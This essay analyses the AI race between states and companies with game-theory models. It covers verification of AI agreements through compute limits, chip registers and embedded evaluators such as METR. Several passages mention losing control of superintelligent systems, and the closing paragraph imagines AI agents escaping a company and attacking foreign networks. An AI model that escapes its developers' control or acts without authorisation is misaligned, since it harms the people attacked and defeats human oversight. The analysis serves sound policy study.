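Speaker Johnson's warning against rules that Congress does not yet understand is a case for waiting, and an invented example shows when waiting makes sense. A technology has a 30% chance of being harmful. Controlling it now saves 100 if it is harmful and costs 20 if it is not, so the expected value of control is

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16

If the government waits a year, it will learn the truth. It then avoids a pointless control if the technology is harmless, but if the technology is harmful, a year of harm reduces the saving from 100 to 80. The government may also find that it can no longer act. If r is the chance that it still can, waiting is worth

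0.3 × 80 × r = 24r

Waiting is better only if 24r is more than 16, which means that r must exceed two thirds. Two people who agree on every other number will therefore disagree about waiting if one puts r at 90% and the other at 40%. The answer changes with the chance of harm:

| Chance of harm | Value of control now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8 | 8r | always, if r is above zero |
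| 20% | 4 | 16r | r is above 25% |
| 30% | 16 | 24r | r is above 67% |
| 40% | 28 | 32r | r is above 88% |
| 50% | 40 | 40r | never |

Trump's position belongs in the top row, where r hardly matters. For people who take the danger seriously but are unsure of it, the answer depends on r. Kapoor and colleagues give reasons to think r is fairly high for harms that come with gradual adoption. It is close to zero for an irreversible catastrophe, or for a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded. Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to expect r to fall as the industry grows.

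The choice between control now and waiting also depends on how much would be lost if the control proved a mistake. At a 30% chance of harm, if an expiry date cut that loss from 20 to 5, control now would be worth 26.5, more than waiting even if r were 100%. If the control entrenched a few large companies and the loss were 40, control now would be worth only 2, and waiting would be better whenever r was above about 8%. Sacks's worry about incumbents is therefore a reasonable argument for waiting, and also for writing rules that expire.

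AI is an example of how people can learn by waiting. Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers could make good use of the extra time with today's models. If he is right, the years since 2023 produced useful knowledge, but the industry also grew much larger in that time and no binding federal law was passed.

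A government can also raise r while it waits. Congress could pass a law now that took effect only if independent tests found a specified danger, such as a model that can take over computer networks without human help. The law would place little burden on companies until then, and Congress would not have to win the political fight after the industry had grown. A legislator who is only waiting for information has little reason to oppose such a law.

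## Which game the rivals are playing

The chance of a disaster affects whether a government should wait, but it can also determine whether rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, as in Grace's invented game. A slightly fuller model can show where the boundaries between games lie and what a side should do near them.

### One race, three games

The numbers in this model are made up for illustration. Two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. If both hold back, each gets 50. If there is a disaster, the prize is destroyed and each side loses 200, whoever caused it.

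A side that races alone wins unless it causes a disaster, which happens with probability q. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the probability of disaster is p. Two racers may be more dangerous than one, because each cuts precautions to stay ahead of the other, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The expected payoffs are:

- race alone: 100(1 − q) − 200q = 100 − 300q
- both restrain: 50
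- both race: 50(1 − p) − 200p = 50 − 250p
- restrain alone: −200q

Three sets of probabilities produce three different games:

| Chance of disaster | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 10%, p = 10% | 70 | 50 | 25 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| q = 20%, p = 20% | 40 | 50 | 0 | −40 | Trust dilemma |
| q = 10%, p = 30% | 70 | 50 | −25 | −20 | Chicken |

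When both probabilities are 10%, a side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 70 instead of 50 if the rival holds back, and 25 instead of −20 if the rival races. So both sides race and get 25 each, half of what each would get if both held back.

At 20%, racing against a restrained rival yields only 40, so a side that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. If it expects its rival to race, it will also race, because racing then yields 0 and holding back yields −40.

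Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. In the model, a side still does better by racing if its rival holds back (70 instead of 50). But if the rival is racing, joining in raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 30%, and holding back is slightly better (−20 instead of −25). The game has two stable outcomes, each with one side racing and the other holding back, and each side wants to be the one that races.

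Reassurance helps in a trust dilemma, but it can backfire in chicken. With these payoffs, a side in chicken should race if it is more than 20% confident that its rival will hold back, so a convincing promise of restraint encourages the other side to race. A driver can win at chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Similarly, a president who declares that nothing will stop the national AI programme might make a rival give way. In a trust dilemma, the same speech would start the race that both sides wanted to avoid. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither the promise nor the threat would make a difference.

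### Where the boundaries lie

Racing alone is worse than joint restraint when 100 − 300q is less than 50, or when q is above 1/6 (about 17%). Above that level, neither side wants to race if the other has stopped.

Another boundary concerns a rival that is already racing. Holding back is better than joining in when −200q is more than 50 − 250p, or when p is more than 0.2 + 0.8q. If q is 10%, p has to exceed 28%. The two boundaries together give four possibilities:

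| | p below 0.2 + 0.8q | p above 0.2 + 0.8q |
|---|---|---|
| **q below 1/6** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **q above 1/6** | Trust dilemma | Both restrain |

In the bottom right corner, restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. With q at 20% and p at 40%, for example, a country would hold back even if it knew its rival was racing, so there would be no impasse.

The figure of 1/6 comes from the invented payoffs. If W is the value of winning, R the value of joint restraint and D the cost of a disaster, racing alone is worse than joint restraint when

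q > (W − R) / (W + D)

As in Grace's game, a worse disaster lowers the threshold, to 5% if the loss from a disaster is 900 and to 1% if it is 4,900.

The threshold also depends on the value of restraint. If both sides expect a short pause followed by safe AI, joint restraint might be worth 80, and the threshold would be about 7%. If they expect to wait decades for new medicines, it might be worth 20, and the threshold would be 27%. Two governments could agree about the danger but disagree about which game they are playing, because one expects a pause to end and the other does not.

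### How confident a side must be

Joint restraint is possible in a trust dilemma, but restraint is still not the safe choice. Suppose both probabilities are 20%, and t is a side's confidence that its rival will hold back. The side expects a payoff of 50t − 40(1 − t) if it restrains and 40t if it races. Restraint is better only when t is above 80%.

Stopping is risky because the possible gain is much smaller than the possible loss. A side that stops gets 50 instead of 40 if its rival also stops, but −40 instead of 0 if its rival races. A government that sees a 70% chance of its rival stopping should still race.

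The confidence it needs falls as the danger rises. These figures assume that one racer is as dangerous as two:

| Chance of disaster | Confidence needed before restraint is better |
|---|---|
| 17% | 98% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 50% | 20% |

A trust dilemma just above the threshold is almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma. Whether a government can become 80% or 98% confident in a rival depends largely on how well it can check what the rival is doing.

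Fear of the rival's victory also raises the confidence needed. So far, losing has been worth nothing in the model. If losing were worth −100, because the winner would dominate the loser, a side facing a 20% chance of disaster would need to be 89% confident before it held back. The threshold of 1/6 would not change, because it comes from comparing racing alone with joint restraint, and the side does not lose to its rival in either case.

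*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, uses a similar model to answer people who think an agreement is hopeless. One of them, Hunter Ash, argues that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building superintelligent AI and using it are the same act. A country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with, so in his view mutual restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

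The post replies that the probability of doom needs to be that high only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, a 10% chance of it is enough to make the game a trust dilemma. This is a good answer to the claim that both sides must want to race, but a weaker one to Ash's worry about a rival that builds in secret, because a side that fears losing needs more confidence that its rival is holding back before it will do the same.

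Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the post, is that a leader who would otherwise die of old age might hope that superintelligence would bring a vastly longer life, and so put an enormous value on getting it soon. That would raise the threshold, perhaps by a lot. The post's author replied that most government decision-makers are not thinking about life extension, although the heads of AI companies may be.

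### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

RAND, an American research institute, published an analysis whose title suggests that it is. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, actually reach a conditional result. In their model, two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Whoever develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) first gets A, and the other gets B from using it later. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace against an accelerating rival still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

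(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. If c is larger than that, the countries are in what the paper calls a coordination game, which has the same order of preferences as a trust dilemma. In an invented case where A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the threshold for c is 24. If the loser can soon copy or buy the technology, so that B is 70, the threshold falls to 9. Joint restraint therefore becomes stable at a lower level of danger when a breakthrough spreads faster.

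RAND's model can hardly produce a game of chicken, because in it one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. Slowing down while the other accelerates would make nobody safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. Whether they do is partly a technical question. If the main risk is that somebody builds an uncontrollable system, one reckless laboratory may be enough. The second racer adds a lot of danger if the main risk is instead that close competition forces both laboratories to skip tests, or that military forces run by AI clash in a crisis.

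The paper also has a version in which the countries choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives. In each round without AGI, both countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have. With the same invented figures and a shared cost of 15, accelerating has an advantage of 9 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, joint restraint is stable as long as steady development earns at least 1 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 50%, steady development has to earn at least 9 more.

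That helps only if caution is profitable in the meantime, and it may not be. A company that releases better products sooner usually earns more from them. If acceleration has higher returns before AGI as well as after it, the ordinary market makes restraint harder. The version with changing strategies is more hopeful, because when AGI is far off, the threat of permanent acceleration can sustain restraint if both countries earn more by staying slow than they would if both sped up.

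Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race, that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But such governments would have reason to attack a rival's data centres before the rival finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. On these assumptions, winning is worth much less than advocates suppose.

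This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large but ordinary advantage, like a better air force, because the dangers of war and loss of control may then be smaller too. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, and argue that a non-negligible probability is enough. That is true only if the harm is large enough, as the threshold formula shows.

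They also give an example in which racing remains rational. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build the technology, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. Racing is then half as risky as stopping. If the United States thought the chance that China would build it was only 5%, stopping would be safer, even though the technology was the same.

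Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with the payoffs that they think advocates of racing have in mind and revise them in stages:

| Stage of the argument | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A decisive advantage is less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
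| Cooperation reduces the risks | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. The increased danger of a joint race does not end the prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone is still the best outcome. Doubt about a decisive advantage produces a tie between racing alone and joint restraint. The game becomes a trust dilemma when the paper adds the benefits of cooperation, so a critic who thinks no agreement would hold can reject that step and keep the tie. The paper could have strengthened its case by lowering the payoff for racing alone when it introduced the dangers, because a country without a competitor can also lose control of its own system.

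Besides espionage, the paper gives two main reasons to doubt that a country could gain a decisive advantage. A small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival that is only slightly behind, and a country that is falling behind can resort to sabotage.

A threat of sabotage would change the game. In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 70. If sabotage stopped a lone racer 30% of the time and left it with nothing, racing alone would be worth 49, just below the 50 from joint restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about a proposal for states to threaten to disable each other's most advanced AI projects by sabotage, cyberattack or, as a last resort, missiles. A state might bomb a data centre by mistake and start a nuclear war, and the threat would weaken once developers no longer needed huge data centres to make progress.

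The paper takes no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless, a case it considers unrealistic. In the illustrative trust dilemma, the country should race in that case. A government that has convinced itself its rival will race regardless will therefore find little in the paper to change its mind.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, finds that risks which build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems, could create conditions for cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models how safety depends on which developers compete with each other. When every developer had the same number of competitors, the pattern of safe and unsafe development was almost the same as when all competed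 with all. When a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe development fell in almost all the conditions tested. Regulators might therefore achieve a lot by influencing a few well-connected companies, although the result may not apply to a frontier with only a handful of companies.

### What the rivals believe

Rivals decide whether to race based on the chance of disaster they believe in, but the true chance determines how the race ends. Suppose the true chance is 30%, whether one side races or both do. Two governments that knew this would be in a trust dilemma, and each would need to be only 47% confident that the other would hold back to do the same. If both believe the chance is 10%, they will race, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma.

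One sceptical government is enough to cause a race. If country A thinks the chance is 10%, it will race whatever B does. If B thinks the chance is 20%, it will hold back only if A does, so once B learns what A believes, B races as well. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the benefits and risks in the same way, and they list different perceptions among the things their model leaves out. For the United States and China, this may be the most important omission.

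The people who make these decisions disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put it at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, presumably puts the chance near zero. Which game they think they are in also depends on how bad they expect a disaster to be. In the illustrative model, a 10% chance makes the race a prisoner's dilemma if the loss from a disaster is 200 and a trust dilemma if it is 900.

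The post also notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned in a speech the risk of losing control of AI, but a speech is weak evidence of what a leader believes. A country in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to exaggerate the danger, because it gains by frightening its rival into stopping. In a trust dilemma, it has a reason to report the danger honestly, but its rival may not know which game the country thinks it is playing. Scientists whom both governments trust could therefore do more than warnings from either government, by giving both sides the same estimate of the danger and letting each know that the other has seen it.

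An all-out race between states may not have begun yet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between leading countries, and that many developers published their models' weights. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no Chinese rush to superintelligence.

### An experiment with 338 people

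These models assume that people will work out the payoffs and act on them. In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

Each participant ran an imaginary company and competed with one other participant. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without knowing what the other would choose. A safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both players chose safe development, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player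 who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

The winner then risked losing everything. A player who had always been unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later.

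The rules make it possible to work out what two players would expect to earn in a race of average length, nine rounds, if both always made the same choice:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices actually made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

At 10%, these two courses posed no dilemma, because two unsafe players would do slightly better than two safe ones. At 90%, two unsafe players would lose almost everything, yet people still chose to be unsafe more than half the time. The 10% group differed modestly from the others, and the difference could partly reflect who took part. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, although nationality did not significantly predict unsafe choices.

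The maximum risk may have mattered so little partly because a single unsafe choice won the whole prize against a rival who was safe in all nine rounds. Even with a 90% maximum, that choice carried only a 10% risk and raised expected earnings from 59 to about 99. Companies may face a similar incentive if they can win a market by skipping one test.

After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that a player had roughly twice the odds of being unsafe if their rival had been unsafe in the previous round. Another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, found a smaller effect that narrowly missed statistical significance.

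The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had been safe in a round, the one behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice. Among players who had just been unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

The experiment's results are consistent with people matching their rivals' recklessness, as they would in a trust dilemma. But they can't show that states or AI companies are in one. Players could lose only a few pounds, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could also harm rivals and everyone else. A single round was not a prisoner's dilemma, because two unsafe players earned more than two safe ones. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people behave without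 competition.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with language models as players. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for one model to 83% for another, compared with 56% for people. These figures are weak evidence of how a real race would go. When the researchers tested another model's understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time.

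### How to tell the games apart

A better experiment would have a disaster wipe out both players' earnings and compare people who have a rival with people who don't. It could also vary how much the players know about each other's estimates of the danger, to test whether shared information about risk is enough to produce restraint. It would not reveal what the leaders of the United States or China want.

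Their responses to each other would tell us more, because the three games predict different ones:

| Game | If A convincingly stops | If A convincingly commits to racing |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | B races | B races |
| Trust dilemma | B stops | B races |
| Chicken | B races | B stops |

Neither observation alone shows which game a rival is playing. A rival that speeds up when the leader does could be in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, and one that carries on when the leader stops could be in a prisoner's dilemma or chicken. A country that is six months behind might also use the leader's pause to catch up before stopping, and for those six months it would look determined to win.

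If a country with a large lead keeps cutting precautions when it knows that its rivals have stopped, it prefers racing alone to joint restraint, and the race is not a trust dilemma. If it slows down, it was probably racing out of fear. Confidential budgets would help to show what each government believes about the danger, since a government has little reason to pay secretly for precautions that slow its own programme unless it takes the risk seriously.

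## Whether rivals can check each other's compliance

In the illustrative trust dilemma with a 20% chance of disaster, each side had to be at least 80% confident that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. Verification can provide that confidence. Suppose a government is 50% sure that its rival has stopped, and its inspectors then find nothing wrong. If the inspectors catch 90% of cheats and never raise a false alarm, the government's confidence rises to 91%. If they catch only half, it rises to 67%, and the government should still race because its confidence is below 80%.

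Inspections have to be better when the parties start out suspicious, or when the danger is only just high enough to make the game a trust dilemma, in which case each side needed 98% confidence:

| Confidence before the inspection | Cheats inspectors must catch to raise it to 80% | To raise it to 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 98% |
| 70% | 42% | 95% |

Inspections also deter cheating, since a rival that expects to be caught has less to gain from it. In a prisoner's dilemma, they help only if getting caught leads to a penalty. Without inspections, a state can cheat for years, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention.

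### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Arms control is rare, even though two states that both limit their weapons save money and can leave the balance between them unchanged. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base. Fear of secret cheating is not enough of an explanation, they argue, because a state can let inspectors look wherever they like, and enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary.

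In their model, one state could secretly build a new weapon while another state watches it. Leaving aside the lower weight that states put on later payoffs, the first state keeps an agreement not to build if

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the first state's secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. G is how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort.

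Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 100 and k is 4. The first state complies if the chance of detection is at least 56%. If the weapon is more valuable, with G at 120, that chance must be at least 78%.

The agreement must also be safe for the state under inspection. If inspectors learn too much, the inspecting state may do better by attacking or building up its own forces. Suppose that happens once inspections can catch 40% of cheats, but compliance requires inspections that catch 56%. No agreement is then possible. If the inspected state could safely allow inspections that catch 70%, any detection rate between 56% and 70% would work.

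In the model, if inspections reveal only whether a side is complying, an agreement is possible however great the temptation to cheat, even if the weapon would be decisive. With perfect monitoring, a cheater gains nothing it could not have gained without the agreement. This directly challenges the structural view, which treats a decisive prize as a reason agreements fail. But when the temptation is large, the agreement requires near-perfect monitoring, and in a race the side that complied must also be able to restart as fast as the cheater.

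A state with little to hide can still refuse inspectors, as Britain did between the world wars. British officials feared that inspections would reveal how far the country's military stocks had dwindled, and that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it. Iraq is a more disputed example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security service that protected him. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Iraq's fear of what inspections would expose, although Iraq also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to dislike permanent inspections.

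"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" finds the same trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off is therefore a common obstacle, but the finding doesn't show how many of those races would have ended without it.

### The missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 overcame the problem of verification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of land-based missiles carried on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the first round of talks, American negotiators proposed inspections of nearly any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet side refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories.

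In the second round, the United States asked for access to only one missile production plant. It devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. American officials knew that these measures would miss some violations but judged that they would catch enough. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

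The inspections worked because the negotiators had designed them to answer a narrow question. An equivalent inspection for AI would show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model without revealing how the permitted ones work.

### What outsiders can see of AI development

The most detailed plan for checking compliance with an AI agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty and a commentary on what inspectors could detect. It measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

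| What an inspector would check | How well it can be checked |
|---|---|
| New AI chips | Well: TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, though China has a growing supply chain of its own |
| Data centres | Well at 100,000 H100s and probably at 10,000; unclear at 1,000; poorly below 100 |
| Power use | Helps to find large sites, but gives only clues about what the chips are doing |
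| Staff | Partly: only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, so inspectors can interview them and protect whistleblowers |
| Algorithms | Poorly: a better training method is an idea and needs no new building |
| Copied model weights | Poorly: they are computer files, and a stored copy uses no chips |

Rivals can monitor each other's large data centres much as they monitored battleships in the 1920s and 1930s. The naval treaties of that period could limit big warships without inspections because the ships took years to build and spies could count them. Algorithms are harder to monitor, like the aircraft industry of the time, which governments gave up trying to limit partly because they could not tell civilian production from military.

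Weights also make the timing of an agreement important. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit in the draft treaty, and many had published the weights. The treaty would ban large-scale retraining of these models but would not recall them. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. An agreement reached after models capable of such work exist would need more intrusive monitoring.

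### How inspectors would check a limit on training

The draft treaty limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, used about three times the maximum.

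Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into a declared site and submit a register of the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

Before a run that needed approval, the developer would submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the operations required. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they could not take any data away. During the run they could use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and records of what the chips had done. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

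Inspectors would also rerun a random sample of the recorded work to check that it matched the records. If 2% of the records were false, a sample of 150 would include at least one false record about 95% of the time. This test works only for registered chips. To find undeclared chips, the treaty relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

Much of this has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But unlike uranium, which is the same everywhere, training code and data are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Under the draft treaty, a rival's inspectors would see them, and the treaty's technical body could request copies of the model. According to Chatham House, China objects to this kind of access. The draft would allow lighter inspections of military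 and intelligence sites, which makes it safer for governments to sign but means the most worrying sites would get the weakest checks.

Chips that could report on their own use might reveal less than people on site would. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions secure enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate. They see no substitute for people on site until such chips are ready.

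### Better algorithms, smaller computers

Compute limits rest on the assumption that dangerous models need a lot of compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer cast doubt on that assumption in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wrote that recent gains in capability had come mainly from better algorithms, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that outside estimates of the compute used had typically been too high.

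At the speeds assumed in the draft treaty, about 13,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. A data centre of that size could probably still be found. But 10²⁶ is an upper bound, and *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that many models used "considerably less". A run of 10²⁵ would take about 1,300 H100s, and Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could find a site in that size range. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. A reply to the post pointed out that "most" models may not include the largest ones, so the best model of 2026 could still have needed much more compute.

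The draft treaty's limit is at least a hundred times lower than 10²⁶ operations, so the disclosure doesn't make the limit useless. The greater danger is that training will become more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that could stay unmonitored, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After three years of progress at that rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in under a month.

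One reason to expect a slower decline in small clusters is that many algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A compute limit would therefore also deny developers part of the benefit of better algorithms. Davidson does not estimate how large this effect would be under a treaty. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

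A treaty body could lower the limit as algorithms improved, as Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes. Inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues think nobody should monitor. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that without such a restriction, progress would continue through data and algorithms, and it examines how to check compliance. But relying on interviews and whistleblowers is a much weaker check than counting chips, particularly where speaking out is dangerous.

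Limiting what models can do would be better, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Loss is easy to calculate, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

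### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies that want to check each other's compliance face the same trade-off as states, except that they risk exposing trade secrets rather than military ones. A third party could solve this by inspecting everything but reporting only on compliance. Coe and Vaynman list such a third party as one factor that makes arms control easier, provided both sides trust it to be impartial and to keep their secrets.

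In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company with employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He called this the key step for making any promised slowdown verifiable.

By mid-October, Anthropic had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

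The arrangement's first results came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and could disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A rival can therefore learn what METR concluded but has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

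Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is the most serious, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Nuclear power is a closer model, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial plant. But legal authority is not enough by itself. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that the bank's supervisors had identified problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

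METR could tell OpenAI whether Anthropic is keeping a promise without the power to punish Anthropic, provided it had enough access to find out and enough independence to be believed. The larger gap is that evaluators at one company reassure its rivals but don't show that company whether its rivals are complying. The White House accord includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and Amodei wants a law requiring embedded ones, but neither yet gives every leading company a way to check the others.

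Evaluators also need something definite to measure. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. An independent auditor would check the figures. An agreement could then cap that share. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%, and more of the chips serve customers instead. They judge the basic version of the proposal too weak to verify a slowdown, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

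The figures are of little use unless companies agree on what counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a definition that includes some harmless work to one that misses work that speeds up progress. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but companies would then have no reason to move chips to safety research.

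### The line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have nothing comparable. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to discuss AI's risks and benefits, with a dialogue scheduled for November. They also agreed to improve communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

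The channel could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

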